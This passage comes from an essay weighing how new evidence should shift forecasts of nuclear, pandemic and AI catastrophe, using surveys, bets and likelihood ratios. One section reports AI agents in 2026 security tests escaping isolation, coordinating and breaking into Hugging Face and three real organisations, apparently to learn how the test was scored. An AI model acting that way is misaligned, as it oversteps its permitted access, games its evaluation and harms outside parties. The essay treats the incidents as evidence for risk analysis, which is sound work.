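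Suppose the new information justifies doubling the yearly risk of a large nuclear war. A forecaster who had given 5% over twenty years should raise her forecast to 6.2% if she thinks the extra danger will last five years, and to 9.8% if she thinks it will last all twenty. The war in Ukraine could end within a few years, but the collapse of arms control and the building of new weapons are reasons to expect the danger to last longer. A forecast near 10% is therefore defensible, but most of the rise depends on how long she expects the extra danger to last.

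The new information doesn't explain the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in 2024, since both groups could read about the same war. It also can't explain high estimates that experts gave before it arrived. New START's expiry and the conflicts of 2025 came after the 2024 survey.

### What Covid-19 taught forecasters about pandemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compared Covid-19, which many people saw as a once-in-a-century disaster, with 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. Among the larger epidemics, those twice as intense were only about 40% less frequent, so severe epidemics were less rare than one might expect.

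When Marani and colleagues did their study, Covid-19 was killing about 0.33 people per thousand each year. Using the rate at which new epidemics had appeared between 2000 and 2019, they estimated that an epidemic at least this intense should occur every 59 years on average, a yearly probability of 1.7%. But lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths, and modelling suggested that without them the epidemic would have been up to eight times as intense in some countries. An epidemic at least eight times as intense should occur every 209 years on average, a yearly probability of 0.5%.

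In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate a yearly probability of 2% to 3% for an event with Covid-19's death toll. Marani and colleagues' estimate is lower. The two estimates measure severity differently, but together they show how uncertain the frequency of such events still is.

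Anyone who had put the risk at 1% a year or less therefore had some reason to raise it. But Marani and colleagues excluded Covid-19 from the data they used to estimate how intense epidemics tend to be, and most of their evidence was already centuries old in 2019. A forecaster who consulted it only after the pandemic was mainly correcting for having neglected history earlier.

The pandemic itself should have added little information for someone who already knew that history. If the estimate of once in 59 years rested on 345 years of records, equivalent to about six such epidemics, one more would raise the yearly probability from 1.7% to 2.0%. With a starting estimate of once in 209 years, it would rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. These figures are rough because they treat the rate of epidemics as constant.

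The rate of epidemics has varied ninefold since 1600, and giving more weight to recent years can make the danger look smaller. A model with a constant rate puts the average interval between epidemics as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918 to 1920 at 235 years, while using only the frequency of epidemics from 2000 to 2019 gives 400 years. But other researchers have found that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. If the rate of emergence tripled in the coming decades, the interval would fall to 127 years.

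The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and none of these figures is the probability of that. An epidemic that deadly would kill at least 20 people per thousand a year on average, about 60 times Covid-19's intensity and three and a half times that of the Spanish flu. If we extend the fitted curve that far, an epidemic of that intensity occurs about once in 1,000 years, and many would end before killing a tenth of humanity. This extrapolation puts the risk from natural epidemics below 0.1% a year, but records from before 1945 don't show how likely someone is to engineer and release a deadlier pathogen.

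### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a global health emergency. Belge (2026) reported roughly 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, though laboratories had confirmed only eight infections there. Cases had also appeared in both countries' capitals, and the strain has no approved vaccine. WHO (2026) later updated its advice, calling for better security and faster research.

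The outbreak is a serious regional emergency but weak evidence of a coming global catastrophe. WHO did not classify it as a pandemic emergency. Madhav and colleagues estimate that Ebola and similar fevers will kill an average of 26,000 people a year, 72% of them in Africa, compared with 2.5 million for pandemics of respiratory disease. WHO warned that this outbreak could be larger than the figures showed, so a forecaster might reasonably conclude that health authorities are still slow to detect outbreaks, but that justifies a small upward revision at most.

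### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Many experts worry that language models could help people without training make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups could use the rest of the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

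The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted much higher success rates, of 27% with language models and 12% without. They clearly underestimated how hard the work would be. But the trial didn't disprove their view that the models would roughly double a novice's chances. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

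The study did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose to do this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less confidence than a planned test.

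Making a harmless virus in an equipped laboratory is only one part of a biological attack. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and these steps would make success harder for a real attacker. But newer models may offer more help, and trained biologists may benefit more than novices because they can spot a model's mistakes.

The trial is therefore a reason to lower forecasts that assumed mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026 or the rest of the century. Given the trial and the epidemic records, high forecasts of engineered catastrophe depend mostly on expectations about future technology and who might use it.

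### Faster progress in AI

The new information about AI mostly concerns what it can do. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. When LEAP began a survey on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that was already close to the 3.4 hours the median expert predicted for the end of the year.

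The record doubled in eighteen days because METR published one new result, so the eighteen-day gap doesn't measure how fast the technology was improving. Software tasks are also only part of what people do. Still, the result is good evidence that AI was progressing faster than many forecasters had expected.

Forecasters have responded with small increases in how much they expect AI to affect society. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how large that effect would be by 2040, on a scale from one to ten where electricity is an eight. The average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by no more than one point. But a large effect could be good or bad, and in the 2026 survey 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on America over twenty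 years to be positive.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

In 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) also broke into computer systems without authorisation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

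These incidents are more relevant to catastrophic risk than a benchmark score, because they show AI agents acting outside their permitted limits in the real world. But breaking into a company's computers is still far from killing a tenth of humanity. The break-ins are also weaker evidence than a finding that AI could survive and spread on its own, which the sceptics in the earlier project said would raise their forecast tenfold.

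Such incidents could also lower the risk by prompting governments and companies to act. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

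### From faster progress to a forecast of catastrophe

LEAP's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 offers a way to estimate how much news about AI progress should change a forecast of catastrophe. LEAP asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

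| Median expert forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only possibilities and q were the probability of rapid progress, the risk by 2100 would be

risk = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

If q, the chance of rapid progress, is 20%, the risk of catastrophe is 3.6%. If impressive new results double q to 40%, the risk rises by less than half, to 5.2%. To raise q that much, the results would have to be 2.7 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, but they would be only about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not.

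By the same calculation, news about speed alone can't justify a forecast above 10%, even for someone who became certain of rapid progress. To reach 20%, they would need evidence that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had thought. The break-ins might be such evidence. If, whatever the speed of progress, the break-ins were 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, they would raise a 3.6% forecast to about 5.2%, as would doubling the chance of rapid progress. LEAP's panelists answered before METR and Anthropic published their accounts, so the 2% and 10% don't reflect them.

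News of a smaller disaster should also have a limited effect, because forecasters already expect one. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. With q at 20%, the two-scenario risk of catastrophe by that date is 1.8%. Since a catastrophe would count as such an event, learning only that such an event will happen by 2050 should raise the risk to 1.8/0.62, or 2.9%. An event that came unusually early or revealed an unexpected kind of failure could justify a larger rise.

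It is hard to know what value of q to use. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. *Introducing LEAP* described the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

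The simpler calculation also leaves out moderate progress. If we still treat the 23% and 28% as probabilities, moderate progress gets the remaining 49%. Its risk is presumably between 2% and 10%, which puts the overall risk anywhere from 3.8% to 7.8%. That range is wider than the change from 3.6% to 5.2% attributed to the news in the simpler calculation. Combining medians also gives only an approximate result.

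New information could therefore justify raising a forecast of AI catastrophe by half, or perhaps doubling it if both the pace of progress and the break-ins count as evidence. It can't explain why some forecasters were already so worried. In the XPT, which ended before ChatGPT appeared, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's median expert gave a lower chance, even assuming rapid progress. The two panels may have contained different kinds of people, but anyone who attributes experts' high estimates to the latest AI news has to explain why the higher estimate came first.

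## What happened after earlier warnings, and how much does that show?

Most of the nuclear and terrorist disasters that experts have warned about since the 1990s did not happen by the dates they gave. This is strong evidence against forecasters who were nearly certain, but weak evidence against anyone who gave a probability of 20% or less. Over the same period, many forecasters gave too little warning of a pandemic and of a major European war.

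### The Lugar survey twenty years later

Lugar's specialists answered four questions about attacks within ten years. The outcomes in the table run to 2015.

| Event within ten years | Median | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% | Disputable |
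| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% | None |

The question about terrorists using chemical weapons is hard to settle. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists.

The survey's forecasts were most clearly wrong about the spread of nuclear weapons. Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire them, and the median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states, so about nine in ten were too pessimistic.

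People have often misread these forecasts. A catalogue of citations by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes a 2005 paper that describes the 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world. In December 2009, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. But the median five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 10%, which implies a 90% chance of no attack.

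### How much one quiet outcome proves

We can judge how much the quiet decade counts against the 20% forecast by comparing it with a hypothetical forecast of 2%. The 20% forecast implied an 80% chance of a decade without a nuclear attack, and the 2% forecast implied a 98% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. A reader who found the two equally credible in 2005 should, by 2015, have given the lower one a 55% chance of being right. An attack would have favoured the higher forecast by 10 to 1.

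The four specialists who said a nuclear attack was certain were wrong, because the decade passed without one. Evidence against more moderate forecasts builds up slowly, as the table shows.

| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Likelihood ratio from one quiet outcome | Independent quiet outcomes needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.96 | 5 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.23 | 15 |
| 5% | 1% | 1.04 | 73 |
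| 1% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 332 |

The third row matches the disagreement between nuclear experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 73 such outcomes in a row on independent questions. Even if 1% were the right forecast every time, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of the 73 events happened. Each event that happened would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1.

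Lugar's four questions are not independent, since the same terrorist groups might have carried out any of the attacks. He estimated that the combined risk of some attack with these weapons within ten years was as high as 70%. If we count no chemical attack as having occurred, the decade passed without any of the four kinds of attack. That outcome was about three times as likely under a forecast of 5% as under one of 70% (0.95/0.30).

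### Terrorism after September 11th

The years since have provided a much stronger test of a forecast by Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb. In March 2007 he told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, though he said it could be 10%, according to the transcript in Arms Control Wonk (2007). The blog's author objected that a 20% chance each year implies a nearly 90% chance of at least one explosion over ten years.

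No such explosion occurred in the next nineteen years. The chance of that is 1.4% if the yearly risk was 20% throughout and 68% if it was 2%, so the record favours the lower rate by about 47 to 1. Garwin could reply that he meant only the year ahead. The relevant evidence would then be one year without an explosion, and the ratio would fall back to 1.2 to 1.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, repeated his conditional forecast in The Washington Times' *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*. He said a terrorist nuclear attack was more likely than not by 2014 if governments did "no more and no less than they are doing today". In 1995 he had warned of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of that decade unless there was a determined programme to prevent it. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, included that warning in a list of terrorism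 predictions.

Allison can fairly say that governments did more than he had assumed. By 2008 he was crediting them with significant progress in securing nuclear material. If their efforts cut the risk over the decade from 50% to 25%, the absence of an attack favours a rival forecast of 2% over his by only 1.3 to 1, instead of almost 2 to 1. But a forecaster who uses this defence should say how much difference the precautions made, because otherwise any new precaution could excuse a failed forecast.

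Other experts predicted attacks with conventional weapons. Mueller's *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* describes 200 senior officials and business executives who in 2003 thought an attack worse than September 11th was likely before the end of 2004. A commercial risk index rated another September 11th-style attack in the United States "highly likely" within the next twelve months, according to CBS News' *Study*, but neither predicted attack happened.

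The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, asked security experts about a longer period. In its first survey, in 2006, more than eight in ten thought an attack on the scale of September 11th was likely within ten years. In 2008 the share was 71%. America had suffered no such attack by 2018. The experts who called an attack likely presumably gave it a chance of more than 50%. Someone who had put the chance at 2% would have given a decade without an attack about twice the probability that they did, so the outcome counts against each of them by about 2 to 1 in that comparison. The two surveys together provide little more evidence than one, because their ten-year periods mostly overlap.

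Forecasts of smaller attacks are harder to judge. In the 2008 survey, 85% of the experts expected an attack within ten years like those in Madrid, which killed 191 people, and London, which killed 52 (Center for American Progress, 2008). In 2016, a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The death toll was close to London's, but he acted alone and used guns instead of bombs, so the experts and their critics could both claim to have been right.

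Some of the alarming forecasts came true. Mueller's list includes Bill Clinton's remark in the 1990s that there was a 100% chance of a chemical or biological attack in America within ten years. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax and killed five people. The attack matched Clinton's description, though it was far smaller than the disasters officials feared.

### A bet on biological disaster

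In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a biological attack or a "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event. The casualties had to occur within six months, and that period had to begin by the end of 2020. The loser would give $400 to charity, according to the science writer Matt Ridley.

Covid-19 easily caused enough casualties to meet the terms of the bet, which Ostertag reproduces. The terms count people who needed hospital treatment, and more than a million people had died by the end of September 2020. But the virus also had to come from an attack or a bioerror, which Rees defined as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He therefore wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory and loses if it spread naturally from animals.

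UnHerd noted that the bet was still unsettled when its deadline passed. Ridley had expected Rees to pay but suspected this would be the wrong result. In June 2021 the New Statesman published essays by Rees and Pinker, including Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, and asked whether it was time to decide a winner. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of the virus.

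Even a clear win would be weak evidence of forecasting skill. The bet didn't record a probability, so Rees would have won the same sum whether he had thought a disaster slightly more likely than not or almost certain. A forecaster who had warned of a pandemic from any source would have been right wherever the virus came from.

### Ukraine in 2022

In March 2022 Samotsvety estimated that someone who stayed in London until 10 April had a 24-in-a-million chance of dying in a nuclear explosion. The group expressed this as 24 micromorts, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of death. It multiplied four probabilities:

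0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

The first is the monthly chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The others are the chances that a bomb would then hit London, that well-informed residents would not have left, and that a person still there would die. The group left out the highest and lowest of the eight forecasts to get 24 micromorts, and the rest ranged from 7 to 61. With those two included, the forecasts varied more than a millionfold, from 0.0001 to 112.5. The group did not recommend leaving the city.

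Scoblic arrived at 0.037%, or 370 micromorts, about fifteen times as high. He differed most from Samotsvety on whether a nuclear war would spread. He gave a 65% chance that London would be hit, and thought Samotsvety's 18% was a confident answer to one of the oldest open questions in nuclear strategy. He pointed out that Russian doctrine includes political centres among its targets, and quoted General John Hyten, then head of America's nuclear forces, who said that a 2018 exercise had ended, as it did every time, in global nuclear war.

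Samotsvety's forecasters replied that a question can be complicated without deserving an answer near 50%. If there were four possible outcomes, from a single accident to a strike on London, someone who knew nothing about their likelihood would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the percentage depends on how the outcomes are listed, because anyone can lower the figure for London by splitting limited war into more categories. He also objected to measuring nuclear war in micromorts and lost hours, which he thought trivialised it and might lead policymakers to neglect it.

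No nuclear weapon hit London, but that barely helps to decide between Samotsvety's forecast and Scoblic's. Samotsvety's figures imply a 0.012% chance of a strike on London in a month, and Scoblic's imply 0.068%. If those rates stayed constant, London would have to go about 450 years without a nuclear strike before the record favoured the lower one by 20 to 1. Their main disagreement is even harder to test, because it is about what would happen after a nuclear exchange began.

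Metaculus (2022) asked thirteen of its most accurate forecasters about events before the end of the year. On 24 March their median forecasts were:

| Event before 2023 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% |
| Russia detonates any nuclear weapon, including in a test | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes in Ukraine | 1% or less |
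| Full-scale nuclear exchange between America and Russia | 0.35% |

None of these events happened by the forecast deadlines. The Belarus forecast was nearly right, since Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived there. Someone who judges forecasts strictly by their deadlines would count it the same as a forecast of something that never happened.

By early October, after Russia had lost ground and Putin had renewed his threats, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. These figures imply that the monthly risk would fall to about 1.1% after the first month, for a total risk of roughly 7% by the end of December, close to the 6% price on Polymarket, a betting site.

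A former senior American official had told Sempere that there was a 20% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of 2022. Sempere thought this too high at the time, but in October he called it reasonable and regretted not deferring to the official. Russia used no nuclear weapon in 2022 or in the year that the October forecast covered. This outcome favours the market's 6% over the official's 20% by only about 1.2 to 1, which is too little evidence to show that Sempere's first reaction was right.

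### Why nobody can score the 50% forecast

Kwong and colleagues report that the American intelligence estimate of 50% was conditional on Ukrainian troops encircling Russian forces at Kherson. Russia withdrew across the Dnipro river in November 2022 before that could happen, so the estimate was never tested. The outcome therefore can't show whether 50% was more accurate than 1% or 99%.

The 50% was the estimated chance of nuclear use if encirclement happened, and the withdrawal prevented that, so the peaceful end of the crisis isn't evidence against the estimate. Suppose two analysts both gave encirclement a 20% chance, but one put the chance that it would lead to nuclear use at 50% and the other at 5%. Before the withdrawal, the first would have put the risk by this route at 10% and the second at 1%. The withdrawal removed that risk under both estimates, so it gives us no reason to prefer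 either.

Russia may even have withdrawn partly to avoid the choice the analysts feared. American officials certainly acted on the estimate, which apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use. If the campaign worked, the estimate helped prevent the strike it described, but the campaign made no difference if Putin never seriously considered one.

### Warnings that were too weak

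A list of disasters that didn't happen makes experts look more alarmist than a full record would. Among the disasters that did happen, Covid-19 is the most important case. In the World Economic Forum's January 2020 risk report, respondents did not rank infectious disease among the ten most likely risks. Microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic long before, but a warning without a date or a probability would have been right whenever the pandemic came.

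A better forecast might have been about 16% over ten years, based on the study of epidemics since 1600, which estimated the yearly probability of one as intense as Covid-19 at 1.7%. If one forecaster had given that ten-year figure in 2010 and another had given 1%, Covid-19 would have been 16 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. A decade without such a pandemic would have been only 1.2 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. The comparison is a little unfair to the second forecaster, because the researchers chose Covid-19's intensity as their threshold after the pandemic had begun. It still shows why one disaster that a forecaster thought very unlikely can count for more than several false alarms.

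Forecasters also underestimated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. In October 2022, a Samotsvety forecaster wrote that a review of superforecasters' predictions had found that their main errors were relying too much on certain base rates and underestimating Putin's willingness to take major risks. He was "hesitant to make the same mistakes twice" when he estimated the chance of nuclear use. The absence of a nuclear attack is too weak as evidence to show whether his caution was a sensible lesson from the invasion or an overcorrection.

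Once the war had begun, forecasters were too pessimistic about Ukraine's defences. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reports that forecasters' estimated chance of Kyiv falling by April dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks. Kyiv held. The forecast fell almost every day, partly because the deadline was approaching, but the post suggests forecasters were also slow to accept how badly the Russian advance was going. They seem to have underestimated one danger and overestimated another within a month.

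### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually look back at forecasts because a disaster has happened, and then praise whoever gave the strongest warning. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster's best strategy is always to predict disaster if critics look only at disasters that happened, and never to predict one if they look only at quiet years.

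Suppose a disaster happens in five years out of a hundred, and nobody can tell in advance which five. The right forecast is 5% every year. The table gives the average Brier scores (lower is better) of three people who never change their forecasts.

| Forecast every year | Five disaster years | 95 quiet years | All 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.000 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 1.805 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
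| 90% | 0.020 | 1.620 | 1.540 |

The accurate forecaster comes first only when all the years count. The forecaster who always says 90% scores very well if only the disaster years are counted, and the one who always says 0% gets a perfect score if only the quiet years are. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards honest forecasts only if critics don't choose which ones to score after seeing the outcomes. Even over the full century, the accurate forecaster barely beats the one who always says 0%. The gap between them would be much wider under the logarithmic score.

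Real records of warnings can also be selected by outcome. Mueller collected failed predictions of terrorism, so his list can show that experts have raised many false alarms but not how often their alarms are false. A list of people who foresaw Covid-19 has the opposite fault, because it leaves out those who predicted pandemics that never came. Even without such selection, rational forecasts can look too high because the feared event is missing from the sample, which is known as the peso problem.

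Lugar's survey is fairer evidence, because he published all of his specialists' forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Most of their errors were overestimates. They expected too many new nuclear states, and at least three of the four kinds of attack they considered did not occur. That supports the view that this group was too alarmed after September 11th. But Lugar questioned only one group, once, and its members gave the attacks moderate enough probabilities that the decade could have had few or no such attacks even if they were right about the danger.

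## Which tests can forecasters set up now?

Forecasters can write down how they would revise their estimates if certain events do or don't happen, then check later whether they followed the plan. They can also forecast smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a few years, and score those forecasts. Both tests can help show whether evidence or alarm is moving the forecasts, though neither can establish the right probability of nuclear war.

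### What near-term accuracy can show

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI, clean energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the tournament's groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

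Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is useful for forecasting a catastrophe, since a no-change rule would put the risk of nuclear war at zero until the day the war began. Similarly, someone who scores well by expecting little to change hasn't shown that they can recognise a real change in danger.

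AI was the main exception to the slow pace of change. The table shows the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
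| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results aren't independent, because they all stem from rapid progress in language models. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on clean energy. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, about twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the actual amount. On all these questions, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more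 accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

The AI results are evidence against one version of the claim of recency bias, which is that recent progress leads experts to expect too much of AI. In 2022, experts underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2025.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so these scores don't support either a high or a low estimate of catastrophe. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions. If the true correlation were 0.2 but luck accounted for half the variation in people's scores, the measured correlation would be about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero even with all 169 participants.

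### Conditional forecasts as commitments

A conditional forecast is also a promise about how to revise. In the 2024 nuclear study, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of various events by 2030, and for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if each event did or didn't happen. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would roughly double the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. The forecast if there is no invasion then has to satisfy

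5% = 25% × 10% + 75% × (forecast if no invasion)

which gives about 3.3%. An expert with these views who sees no invasion by 2030 should lower her forecast by a third.

She should lower it further because time will have passed. If the 3.3% is spread evenly from 2024 to the start of 2045, about 2.4% remains at the start of 2030. An expert who still says 5% must think that something else has roughly doubled the danger, and she should be able to name it. If she can't, her original estimate probably depended less on the threat to Taiwan than she thought. If she cites a new crisis, as experts might at every survey, the organisers can check whether it was among the events she had said would matter.

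The table applies the same calculation to other events and to the study's more exact median for Taiwan, an increase of 2.3 times. A conflict between nuclear-armed states counts only if it kills more than 500 people in a calendar year.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Effect on risk | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times | 11.5% | 2.8% |
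| Conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than America | 10% | 3 times | 15% | 3.9% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 times | 7% | 4.5% |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 times | 20% | 4.8% |

A deliberate detonation would raise forecasts the most, but its absence should barely lower them, because hardly anyone expects one. To test whether experts lower their forecasts when an event doesn't happen, a panel needs events that those experts think are fairly likely.

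Combining medians like this is only illustrative, because real commitments have to be worked out from each expert's own numbers. The 5% comes from 110 experts, but only 36 gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion of Taiwan. At least a quarter of those 36 thought an invasion wouldn't raise the risk at all, so they aren't committed to any reduction. Another quarter thought it would multiply the risk by 5.5 or more. Those answers are inconsistent with a 25% chance of invasion, because any multiplier above four would make the risk from invasion alone exceed the total risk.

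Those numbers aren't always consistent. Williams and colleagues dropped inconsistent forecasts, such as when a participant said that catastrophe would become less likely both if an event happened and if it didn't. They dropped fewer than 5% of forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped. A survey could avoid the problem by calculating the last number from the others and asking the expert whether she accepts it.

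The effects in the table can include what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause, because participants estimated how their forecasts would change if they knew the event would happen. This is the right kind of estimate for a commitment. In the second part of the study, on policies, participants had to count only what a policy would cause. The median expert thought a crisis communications network would cut the risk by 25%, but if governments agreed to build one, that expert might reasonably lower the forecast by more, since the agreement would suggest that relations had improved.

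Advance commitments are most useful when people disagree about what an event would mean. About half the experts would raise their forecasts after an accidental nuclear detonation, while roughly 15% of all participants would lower theirs, often because they thought the detonation would shock governments into acting. Anyone who had recorded either view beforehand would have to explain switching after the accident.

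### Choosing events that would change a forecast

Many of the events people forecast would hardly change their estimates of catastrophic risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find events that would. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then asked for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree.

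The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their risk estimates if it did or didn't happen. A question's value depends on both the event's probability and the size of the revisions. One simple measure is the average squared revision that the answer would cause, divided by the current uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the current risk estimate. Using the nuclear study's medians, this measure is about 3% for whether China invades Taiwan and about 0.5% for whether someone deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, even though a detonation would be more shocking.

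McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, drawn from interviews, with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.025). The most informative of them is whether AI systems will have taken away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

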